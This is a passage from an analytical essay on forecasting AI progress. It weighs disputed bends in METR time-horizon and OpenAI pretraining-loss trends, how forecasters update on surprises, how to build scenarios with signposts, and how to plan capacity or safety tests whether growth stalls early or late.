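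A third reading, from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), combines a jump with a smaller speed-up. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that the points fit well if Anthropic's larger Mythos models brought a one-off gain and the slope then became 1.63 times as steep. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this reading also includes a steeper slope. The choice between dprkay's reading and METR's matters little for a short forecast. METR's line rises by about 29 points a year and dprkay's by about 25, so after a year they differ by less than two months of progress.

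### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The third disputed bend is the steepest. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models as part of a proposal to tie limits on AI development to it. The loss is easy to calculate, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. At each point in a text, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities.

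*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two lines to the results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. At those rates, the loss fell more in nine months than it had in the more than three years before.

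The ratio of the new pace to the old is less certain than either the direction or the recent pace. Different ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The ratio is unstable because the old pace is close to zero. If the loss had been falling by 0.04 a year before the break, the new pace would be only about four times as fast.

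There are reasons to doubt the flat stretch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite being nearly three years apart. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole curve might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits its test sample was small.

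LessWrong user gw (2026) accepts the break in *gw's Shortform* and attributes it to delayed progress. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, described a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, as two years of research paying off at once. On gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated human research and then used computing power it previously couldn't use well. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

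If gw is right, the fair comparison is with the average over the whole period, a fall of 0.04 to 0.05 a year. The loss should fall at roughly that pace again once the delayed work runs out.

Evidence from Anthropic partially supports gw's account. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes the company's own loss curve. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's stayed fairly flat. A delay at OpenAI would explain that difference, but not why Anthropic's loss began to fall faster, if it did. The two companies used different test data, so their figures can't be compared directly.

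### Why the measures bend at different times

The two main records of AI progress, loss and capability indices, show it speeding up at different times. The 2024 break in capability hardly appears in the loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, because much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch index nor the capability index that Kinniment and colleagues developed at METR has a break matching the 2026 one in OpenAI's loss.

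A large break in one input's trend may cause only a small break in the output's. If pretraining had supplied a tenth of OpenAI's earlier gains on the Epoch index, a sevenfold increase in the pace of those gains would raise the total pace by 60%. Even that would have put OpenAI's models about seven points above their old trend by November, which is enough to notice, so the lack of a visible break needs an explanation. METR's tentative explanation, which Techkoll describes, is that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason before answering. This skill improves benchmark scores, but the loss doesn't measure it. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from this skill before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, the total could have risen steadily.

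Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide a rough measure of how separate the two are. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among reasoning models with the same loss, Epoch scores rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). About half of the progress therefore came from something other than a lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this also applies to the leading companies' models.

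The next year or two of data could separate the rival readings.

| Data to collect | If AI is speeding up research | If nostalgebraist or gw is right |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability scores in 2027 | The slope keeps rising as AI improves | The slope stays near its present level |
| OpenAI's capability scores | A second break, since its researchers also rely on AI | No second break |
| Scores from companies that adopt large-scale reasoning training late | Their slopes depend on how much their researchers use AI | A single speed-up when they adopt it, however little they use AI |
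| Loss of OpenAI's next few models | It keeps falling by about 0.16 a year or faster | The fall slows once the delayed work runs out |
| Dates of the ideas behind recent models | Mostly recent, with AI doing much of the work | Mostly from 2024 and 2025, and mostly human |

Raschka asks for another chart that plots OpenAI's loss against training compute instead of dates. If the new models lie on the same curve as the old ones, extra computing power explains the fall in loss. If they lie well below it, OpenAI also has better methods, and the dates of its ideas become the important evidence. A larger test sample would settle Ord's worry.

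The two rival readings are independent. Anthropic's speed-up could come from AI while OpenAI's loss was catching up, or the other way round.

### Updating after a surprise

Shortly after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, the AI Futures Project had to decide how much to change its own forecasts. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the speed-up from AI is about 1.7.) They had published forecasts less than three months earlier. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026.

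Lifland and colleagues' model simulates many possible futures with different assumptions about how AI affects research. To condition it on the surprise, they discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's November figure and made a new forecast from the rest. They were forecasting when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. Kokotajlo had earlier given this an even chance of happening before 2029. In the futures that matched, the median date was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because the futures that matched only the November figure typically had a larger speed-up.

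Conditioning this way is correct if the model is sound and the new figure is accurate. Both are open to doubt here, for different reasons.

Treating METR's uncertain figure as exactly 1.7 discards information. A better method keeps every simulated future and weights it by how probable METR's evidence would be in that future. Suppose the model had given a 30% chance to a speed-up of around 1.3 and a 4% chance to one of 1.7 or more, and METR's evidence is three times as probable under the larger speed-up. The relative weights are then 30 and 12 (4 times 3), so the smaller speed-up remains more than twice as likely. The weighting matters even more if nostalgebraist is right, because AI's share of the speed-up would then be small and there would be little surprise to explain.

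If the figure is accurate, it is a reason to doubt the model itself. Suppose the forecasters had been 90% confident in the model's structure, and a better model would have given the surprising figure a 30% chance instead of 4%. The figure then raises the probability that their model is wrong from 10% to 45%. The futures left after filtering still come from that structure, so they may have reached the right figure for the wrong reasons. Someone who tracks 25 quantities should expect about one 4% result, but this one matters more because it concerns one of the main quantities the model was built to predict.

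A few checks help a forecaster decide whether to keep a model that gave a low probability to what happened. The futures that survive the filter should rest on assumptions that are plausible on other evidence, and they should match data that the filter did not use. The May figure was one such test, and futures selected using the November figure alone typically failed it. Forecasters can also compare the filtered model with simpler methods. Lifland and colleagues got July or September 2027 by extrapolating AI's skill at choosing research directions, and late 2027 by extrapolating the share of research that Anthropic has automated. Self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. These methods rely on overlapping evidence about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

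Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions, and they did not adopt the filtered result unchanged. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Forecasters in their position should widen their range as well as move its centre, because a model that gave a 4% chance to what happened in November deserves less trust about the following year. The filtered model's early median makes it easy to test. If human researchers are still essential by the end of spring 2027, and progress at Anthropic is no faster than in October, the futures that survived the filter will look much less likely.

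## Building scenarios when the probabilities are disputed

Forecasters can average the results of two priors if the forecast's users accept the weights, but sometimes users don't. Informed people may disagree about the model that produces the probabilities, so the same data changes their estimates by different amounts. Or a forecast may have several users, such as government departments or rival companies, none of whom will adopt another's prior.

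A set of scenarios can still be useful to people who disagree about the probabilities. A scenario describes one possible course of events in enough detail to test a plan against it, and people can agree that it deserves a plan without agreeing on how likely it is. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, offers its scenarios as a shared baseline for government departments and stresses that they are not predictions. However, scenarios without probabilities can't show how much to spend on preparing for each one, so a single probability distribution is better whenever its users accept it.

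### Two forecasts thirteen years apart

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, including Daniel Kokotajlo, forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives a much later date from Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose median for full automation is 2040.

The thirteen-year gap exaggerates the disagreement because the two dates are for different events. Full automation covers far more than AI research and, if it includes physical work, also needs capable robots. For the same event, an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, Erdil's probability is about 20% and Kokotajlo's is more than 50%. According to Patel, they agree that this is not a huge difference and that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

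Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagree about the model. Erdil doubts that AI with a fixed pool of chips could keep improving AI research through many orders of magnitude before the gains fizzled out. Kokotajlo thinks progress will probably accelerate a lot once companies have fully automated AI research. Faster gains on benchmarks would not settle this, because Erdil could attribute them to more chips and data. The most useful thing to watch is whether progress speeds up without more chips. Averaging the two probabilities hides this, and gives about 35%, which neither of them believes.

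### Constructing the scenarios

Building scenarios starts with a decision. In the previous section's worked example, a quantity doubles every four months and, if the trend doesn't bend, reaches a threshold of 64 times its present level at month 24. Suppose a regulator wants safety tests ready before then.

The regulator should first vary one uncertainty at a time to find out which ones could change the decision. If the trend bends at month 12, the crossing comes at month 36 with a doubling time of eight months after the bend, month 48 with 12 months and month 84 with 24 months. If growth stops at the bend, the crossing never comes. A regulator who only needs to know whether the crossing will come before month 30 can treat all four cases as one scenario. A regulator whose funding ends at month 40 needs to know the growth rate after the bend. The other uncertainties that usually matter are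 the date of the bend and whether growth speeds up first.

Four possible dates for the bend and four growth rates after it, each with or without an earlier speed-up, make 32 combinations. The regulator can merge those that call for the same action and keep perhaps four or five. An unlikely scenario may be worth keeping if nobody has prepared for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, compares this with the work of defence planners, who prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

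Each scenario should then include a claim that events could prove wrong. "AI progress slows" is too vague, because progress is always slowing on some measure. A testable claim specifies a quantity, a level, a date and a source for the measurement. Erdil comes close to this standard, expecting that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online games store Steam and control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

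A signpost is an observation, named in advance, that would show which scenario is unfolding. It has to be much more probable in one scenario than in the others. Erdil's predictions make poor signposts for the dispute with Kokotajlo, who presumably also expects AI to do what Erdil predicts. The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would be much better. If Kokotajlo gives it a 55% chance and Erdil 10%, its arrival would be 5.5 times as probable on Kokotajlo's view, but its absence would be only twice as probable on Erdil's. Its absence should therefore change people's minds much less than its arrival would.

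Forecasters can test a signpost in advance by asking people what they would conclude from it. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, to make predictions conditional on hypothetical test results. One question was how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. A result that barely changes people's predictions isn't a useful signpost for them.

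A signpost's date should be the earliest at which the scenarios differ by more than the measurement error. Someone also has to check the signposts often enough. Sarma and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by Yoshua Bengio and others, needed two extra updates in late 2025 because capabilities were advancing too quickly for its yearly schedule.

### What existing sets assume about the bend

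*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. They range from stalled to accelerated progress, so they cover bends in both directions. A summary on the same page as the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* calls all four plausible, without giving probabilities, and says the work contributed to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. A safety review has good reason to use such a set, since its readers include governments with very different expectations of AI.

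The Forecasting Research Institute attaches numbers to its scenarios. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave 339 experts descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would choose each one at the end of that year. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which the paper described as a plateau near current levels. The paper originally reported these figures as the chances experts gave to each scenario. But an expert who is certain that progress will be rapid, and expects a quarter of the panel to disagree, should answer 75% for rapid progress. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a corrected version, which presents the figures as expected shares of panelists.

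*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking directly for the probability of each path. On average, economists gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress and 38.6% to slow progress. The paper also asked for economic forecasts on each path, and these showed that experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

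On the slow path, AI in 2030 can handle half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. That sounds much like a time horizon of eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours on METR's tasks in February 2026, a month before Karger and colleagues' paper appeared. The comparison is rough because they count a capability only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The slow path therefore requires no further growth on METR's measure but may require substantial improvement in real freelance work. It also doesn't specify when the trend bends before 2030.

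People who disagree about how likely each scenario is can still use the same conditional forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert gave 0.08% by 2030 if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the risk at 0.26%, and someone who gave it 60% would put it at 0.63%.

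In their review, Sarma and colleagues assign no probabilities of their own and recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios. They group experts by their beliefs. Those who think scaling will be enough expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, between the late 2020s and early 2030s. Those who think AGI needs new methods expect it anywhere from the mid-2030s to after 2050. A separate group expects the economy to change slowly however fast the technology improves. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement will continue, though at varying rates. They list several possible causes of a lasting stagnation, including tighter credit and a public backlash, but do not develop that scenario, so a planner worried about an early bend would need to add it.

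The review suggests that governments reassess their plans when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or when it has largely automated more than half of AI research. The first may be close, since GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is one doubling short of two working weeks, though only at a 50% success rate. But Sarma and colleagues warn against tripwires that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks without any dramatic policy change, and people argue about what a milestone means even after AI reaches it. People can still use a signpost to commit to reassessing their plans by a certain date.

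### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems in which people can't agree on the probabilities. The method tests a plan to find the futures in which it fails, whereas most planning starts with a forecast and looks for the best plan. Analysts run the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and mark the failures. They then look for a simple description that covers most of the failures, change the plan to deal with them, and run it again. These descriptions can serve as the scenarios.

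A small version is possible by hand. Suppose that the regulator in the worked example can have its tests ready at month 24 and has funding until month 36. The plan fails if the quantity crosses the threshold while no tests are running. Consider 21 futures:

- one with no bend
- 16 with a downward bend at month 3, 9, 15 or 21, after which the doubling time is 8, 12 or 24 months or growth stops
- four with an upward bend at one of those dates, after which the doubling time is two months.

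The plan fails in 13 of the 21 futures. In all four futures with an upward bend, the crossing comes before the tests are ready. In nine of the futures with a downward bend, it comes after the money has run out. The regulator could prepare simpler tests by month 18 and make the funding renewable. With these changes, the plan fails in only two futures, when growth speeds up at month 3 or month 9. More generally, it fails if growth doubles in speed at any time in the first year.

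The regulator then only needs people to judge whether a speed-up in the next year is likely enough to justify having the tests ready even sooner. They don't have to agree on whether full automation will come in 2027 or 2040.

The counts depend on which futures the regulator chose to include, so they are not probabilities. Adding more dates for an upward bend, for example, would have made both plans look worse. The method also cannot reveal a failure in a future that nobody thought to include.

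### How scenarios mislead

A detailed story feels more likely than it is. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has only a 35% chance. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told such a story month by month in *AI 2027*, with two alternative endings, and described it as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a clarifying note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians can be later than the most likely year because AGI could come many years after 2027 but only a few years before it. According to Sarma and colleagues, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved to about 2030 by late 2025, before the evidence from Anthropic moved it earlier again.

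Readers tend to take the middle of three scenarios as the forecast. Calling it "moderate" encourages this, but what counts as moderate depends on the other two scenarios and can soon go out of date. For example, in the moderate scenario in Karger and colleagues, AI in 2030 can automate almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and GPT-6 Astra already completes about half of METR's tasks of that length. Using an even number of scenarios removes the middle one, and naming each after its cause, such as "chip shortage", makes it harder to read the set as a scale from low to high.

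The scenarios may also share a mistaken assumption about growth, as survey forecasts easily can. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that began on 20 April, when the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The experts' figure implies a doubling time of about seven months, METR's original estimate. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

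The same experts gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of two and a half to three years, so the two answers together imply that the trend bends sharply at about the start of 2027. Medians from separate questions can be inconsistent, and the experts may not have noticed the bend. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, as is usual, AI has already reached eight hours.

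Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same error more widely. Over the previous 18 months, AI had progressed faster than nearly all forecasters expected, including superforecasters, AI experts and Todd. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they were off only slightly. A set of scenarios drawn from everyone else's forecasts would have looked varied but left out what happened. One precaution is to list the assumptions that all the scenarios share and, for each assumption, write at least one scenario that breaks it.

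### A set for AI time horizons

The following four scenarios are for a regulator who needs 18 months to prepare tests for models with a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. In all four, the horizon is 40 hours at the end of 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months until the end of March 2027.

| Scenario | Growth from April 2027 | Horizon on 30 September 2027 | Reaches one working year | Signpost |
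|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early bend | Doubles every 12 months | 100 hours | Early 2032 | Below 150 hours on 30 September 2027 |
| Trend holds | Doubles every 3.6 months | 230 hours | September 2028 | Between 150 and 400 hours on that date |
| AI speeds up research | Doubles every 1.8 months | 720 hours | December 2027 | Above 400 hours on that date, and at least doubles again by the end of the year |
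| Speed-up meets a chip shortage | Doubles every 1.8 months until October, then every 19 months | 720 hours | Early 2030 | Above 400 hours on that date, but less than doubles by the end of the year |

If the trend holds, a regulator who starts now will be ready about two months before the crossing. In the third scenario, the tests come six months late. The fourth looks like the third until October 2027 but gives the regulator about two more years. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's model would probably give the third scenario more weight than someone who accepts Erdil's, but both can use the same table.

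If METR's estimates are accurate to within a factor of two 95% of the time, a signpost based on a single reading would make an early bend look like a continuing trend about one time in eight. METR may also be unable to measure horizons of several hundred hours when the reading is due, so each signpost needs a substitute measure, such as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

All four scenarios assume that longer horizons on METR's tasks mean more ability in real work. A company deciding how much work to give to AI should add a fifth, in which the benchmark trend holds but real-work horizons double only every seven months. Naam's comparison put OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at roughly 12 minutes in September 2026. That horizon would reach about one hour by the end of 2027 if it doubled every seven months, and more than four hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. An internal horizon below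 two hours at the end of 2027, for the same mix of work, would suggest the fifth scenario.

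## Making plans that hold whether the bend comes early or late

Even with scenarios and signposts, planners have to make some decisions before anyone knows which scenario is unfolding. A power company has to order a plant years before it needs one, and an AI company has to reserve computing power a year or two ahead. Either company will run short if growth continues longer than it planned for, and will pay for idle capacity if growth stops sooner.

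Expecting the bend too early and expecting it too late seldom do equal harm. If a hospital has too few beds in an epidemic, patients die, while if it has too many, it wastes some money. For a company with heavy debts, idle capacity may be far worse than a shortage. A planner who just builds for the more likely outcome ignores this difference.

### A rule for building ahead

Suppose capacity takes a year to build. Let c be the cost of each unit of demand that the planner can't meet, d the cost of each unit of capacity that stands idle, and p the chance that the trend bends before the capacity opens. An extra unit built for continued growth stands idle with probability p, so its expected cost is pd. Without it, the planner falls short with probability 1 − p, at an expected cost of (1 − p)c. Building is cheaper when pd is less than (1 − p)c, which simplifies to

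p < c/(c + d)

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide each morning how many papers to buy. If an idle unit costs three times as much as a missing one (c = 1, d = 3), the planner should build as long as the chance of a bend is below 25%. If a missing unit costs nine times as much as an idle one, as it might for hospital beds, the cut-off is 90%, so the hospital should prepare for growth even when a bend is much more likely than continued growth.

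Under the Lindy rule, an AI trend that began in 2019 has a 12.5% chance of bending within a year, and one that began in 2024 has a 33% chance. With a cut-off of 25%, the earlier start date favours building and the later one favours not building. Averaging the two probabilities gives 23%, just below the cut-off. At that probability, the expected cost per unit is 0.69 for building and 0.77 for not building, a difference of only 0.08.

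Under the Lindy rule, the condition for building can also be written in terms of the lead time t and the trend's age a:

t < a × c/d

If an idle unit costs three times as much as a missing one, a planner can build two years and four months ahead when the trend has lasted seven years, but only eight months ahead when it has lasted two.

The planner can build for part of a year's growth. Suppose demand doubles every year until the bend and then stays flat. Capacity that customers would need in eight months stands idle only if the bend comes before then. A planner who dates the trend from 2024 should therefore build enough for eight months of growth, which is 59% more capacity than today, while one who dates it from 2019 should build for the whole year, or 100% more.

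### Electricity after 1973

For more than 25 years after the Second World War, US electricity demand grew by about 7% a year, doubling every decade. Utilities expected this to continue and ordered plants that would take ten years or more to build. Then oil prices soared, electricity became more expensive and the economy went into recession. Electricity sales fell slightly in 1974. Over the decade from 1973 they rose by only about 25%, whereas the old trend would have nearly doubled them. A utility that had built for the old trend would have had over 50% more capacity than its customers needed.

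Forecasters lowered their figures slowly. The industry's reliability council, NERC, published a ten-year forecast every year, and its expected growth in peak demand fell from more than 7% a year in 1974 to about 3% in 1983. Each forecast was less steep than the last, so plotted together they looked like the ribs of a fan. The economists Charles Nelson and Stephen Peck called their 1985 study of them *The NERC Fan*. Hoekstra's solar chart shows the opposite error, with forecasts that were repeatedly too low. Utilities could see the slowdown early because they measure their sales precisely, but many thought it was a temporary effect of the recession and expected the old growth to return.

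The best-known failure was the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities that set out to build five nuclear plants in the 1970s. Its cost estimate rose from about $4 billion to $24 billion by 1981. It cancelled two of the plants in January 1982, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that Washington utilities did not have to pay for them. The system then defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal default in US history at the time. Only one of the five plants produced electricity. Construction problems and high interest rates contributed to the failure, but lower demand removed much of the reason to finish the plants.

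The electricity trend was about 28 years old in 1973. With idle capacity three times as costly as a shortage, the lead-time rule would have allowed utilities to build about nine years ahead. That was a little less time than a nuclear plant needed, but far more than the two or three years needed to install a gas turbine. Regulators often let utilities recover the cost of unneeded plants through higher prices, so utilities bore less of the cost of idle capacity than their customers did and had less reason to be cautious.

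### Fibre for traffic that did not come

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid enormous amounts of optical fibre, encouraged by a claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, found that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996 but had since only roughly doubled each year. Over three years, traffic grows nearly 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days, but only eightfold if it doubles every year.

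By 2002 only a few per cent of the new fibre was in use. Global Crossing went bankrupt that January and WorldCom in July, though accounting fraud also contributed to WorldCom's collapse. WorldCom's internet subsidiary had been a main source of the 100-day claim.

The utilities placed many of their orders before their trend bent, whereas the telecoms companies were building after theirs had bent and could have seen this in their own traffic records. Internet traffic kept growing exponentially throughout, so a planner can overbuild disastrously without any plateau, just by using an outdated growth rate. Much of the fibre became useful later, because it lasts for decades in the ground, but by then many of the original investors had lost their money.

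### When the stop does not come

Planners who relied on low solar forecasts made the opposite mistake. Spain expected about 400 megawatts of solar power by 2010 and promised a generous fixed price for the electricity. Developers installed more than 2,500 megawatts in 2008 alone. The government capped the scheme and later cut payments even to plants already running, which led to years of lawsuits from investors.

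Manufacturers could recover from underestimating solar more easily than grid operators could. A company that built too small a factory lost sales, but it could add another in a year or two. A grid operator needs much longer to build new power lines, so the same forecast could do a manufacturer little harm but be expensive for the operator.

### Buying computing power

AI companies now face the same problem as the utilities, but with a trend that grows far faster. At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the "real dilemma" of investing early without knowing how fast revenue will grow, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). He suggested that some companies were taking on too much risk, though he was criticizing competitors. techyes' *Anthropic ai bubble warning* adds that Amodei did not know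 whether Anthropic's revenue would be $20 billion or $50 billion the following year. A company that buys enough capacity for $50 billion in revenue but earns $20 billion has two and a half times the capacity it needs.

Amodei gave a more extreme example in a February 2026 interview with Patel. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, reaching $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, as The Decoder reports. Two more years at that pace would bring it to about $1 trillion in 2027, and the company could in theory order computing power worth about that much. But Amodei said that if it did and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that being off by a year, or growing fivefold a year instead of tenfold, would also bankrupt the company.

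The margin for error in this example is tiny. Fivefold growth from $10 billion gives $250 billion after two years, a quarter of the bill. Revenue would reach only $800 billion if it grew 8.9-fold a year instead of tenfold, a slope just 5% lower on a logarithmic axis. Nobody can estimate the growth rate that precisely from three years of data. Anthropic therefore buys less and accepts the risk of having too little.

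If a unit of computing power costs k and brings in revenue r, a missing unit loses the profit, r − k, and an idle one wastes k. The cut-off in the capacity rule, c/(c + d), is then (r − k)/r, the company's gross margin on computing power. With a margin of 40%, the company should buy for continued growth as long as the chance of a bend is below 40%. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's tenfold growth was about three years old, so under the Lindy rule it had a 25% chance of bending within one year and a 40% chance within two, the longest Amodei thinks a data centre takes. At a 40% margin, buying one year ahead is therefore justified, and buying two years ahead is right at the cut-off.

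Several things can move the cut-off. Customers who can't get enough capacity may leave for good, which makes a shortage more costly. The company can use idle chips for research or sell them. If it recovers half the cost that way, a 40% margin gives a cut-off of 57%. But when growth slows across the industry, everyone has spare chips at once and resale prices collapse, as they did for fibre. Chips also age faster than fibre. If new ones become 30% more cost-effective each year, a chip that stands idle for a year loses nearly a quarter of its value.

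The rule compares average costs, so it is unsuitable when one outcome would bankrupt the company. A purchase that doubles profits four times in five and bankrupts the company one time in five may look good on average, but the company can't repeat it for long. The company should first decide how large a bill it could pay if growth slowed at the worst moment, and apply the rule only to purchases below that limit.

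Revenue and capability are also different trends. Amodei told Patel that even if the technology advances quickly, revenue could take years to follow. An AI company can therefore be right about time horizons and still go bankrupt. For the same reason, someone preparing for the dangers of AI can't take much comfort from a slowdown in revenue.

### Stages and options

The simplest protection is to commit later. A planner who builds in small stages only has to forecast until the next stage opens, which can justify a higher price per unit. For a two-year-old trend and the costs used above, cutting the lead time from a year to six months lowers the chance of a bend during that time from 33% to 20%, which is enough to reverse the decision.

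An option lets a company take the slow, cheap steps now and delay the expensive ones. It might buy land, obtain permits and reserve a grid connection, then wait to see whether growth continues before ordering the chips. Suppose these first steps cost 10% as much as an idle unit. If growth continues, the company completes the unit, but it opens halfway through the period when customers need it, so half the shortage remains. The table compares the expected cost per unit when c = 1 and d = 3.

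| Plan | Seven-year-old trend | Two-year-old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Don't build | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Take the option | 0.48 | 0.43 |

The option is the best choice if the trend is the younger one, and only slightly worse than building if it is the older one, so a planner who takes it doesn't have to determine when the trend began. But it helps only if the planner detects the bend before the option expires. If measurements are accurate to within a factor of two, a halving of METR's latest growth rate takes about seven months to show clearly in a single measurement, so an option that expires after three months would be of little use.

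Some work is worth doing whether the trend bends early or late. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a scenario in which AI progress stalls because its exponential trends turn out to be S-curves. Even then, the company expects major changes as people adopt the models that already exist. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a preview of its Mythos model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and the bottleneck in cyber defence moved from finding flaws to fixing them. Faster ways to fix software would therefore be useful in either case.

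Anthropic considers the stall unlikely because none of the capability trends it measures has bent so far. Data from before a bend are weak evidence about whether one is coming, and a company that sells AI has reasons to prefer the other scenarios. But the case for fixing software faster doesn't depend on how likely a stall is.

### Triggers tied to a level

A plan that starts on a fixed date will start too late if growth speeds up and too early if it slows. A trigger tied to a measured level moves with the trend. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects "further transformative capabilities" when the company's pretraining loss enters a window of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November 2026. At the pace since February, a fall of 0.156 a year, OpenAI's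 models would enter the window in two and a half months and leave it after four. At the pace before February, entering it would take about a year and a half. If the new pace continued, a safety review scheduled by the old pace would be more than a year late, while a review triggered at 0.72 would come in time at either pace.

But if the response takes time, setting a level trigger still requires an estimate of the growth rate. The regulator in the previous section needs 18 months to prepare tests for models with a time horizon of 2,000 hours, so the trigger has to be low enough that growth from there to 2,000 hours takes at least 18 months.

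| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Horizon at which preparation must start |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 | about 700 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5 | about 60 hours |
| 1.8 months | 10 | about 2 hours |

A measurement error of a factor of two halves the safe trigger again, to about 30 hours at 3.6 months per doubling. GPT-6 Astra has already passed that level. A regulator who waited for a clear signal would start too late, and shortening the 18 months would help more than choosing a better trigger.

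Unlike the regulator, a developer can stop at the level until it is ready. The speed of the trend then no longer matters, although the developer has to accept the drawbacks of waiting.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

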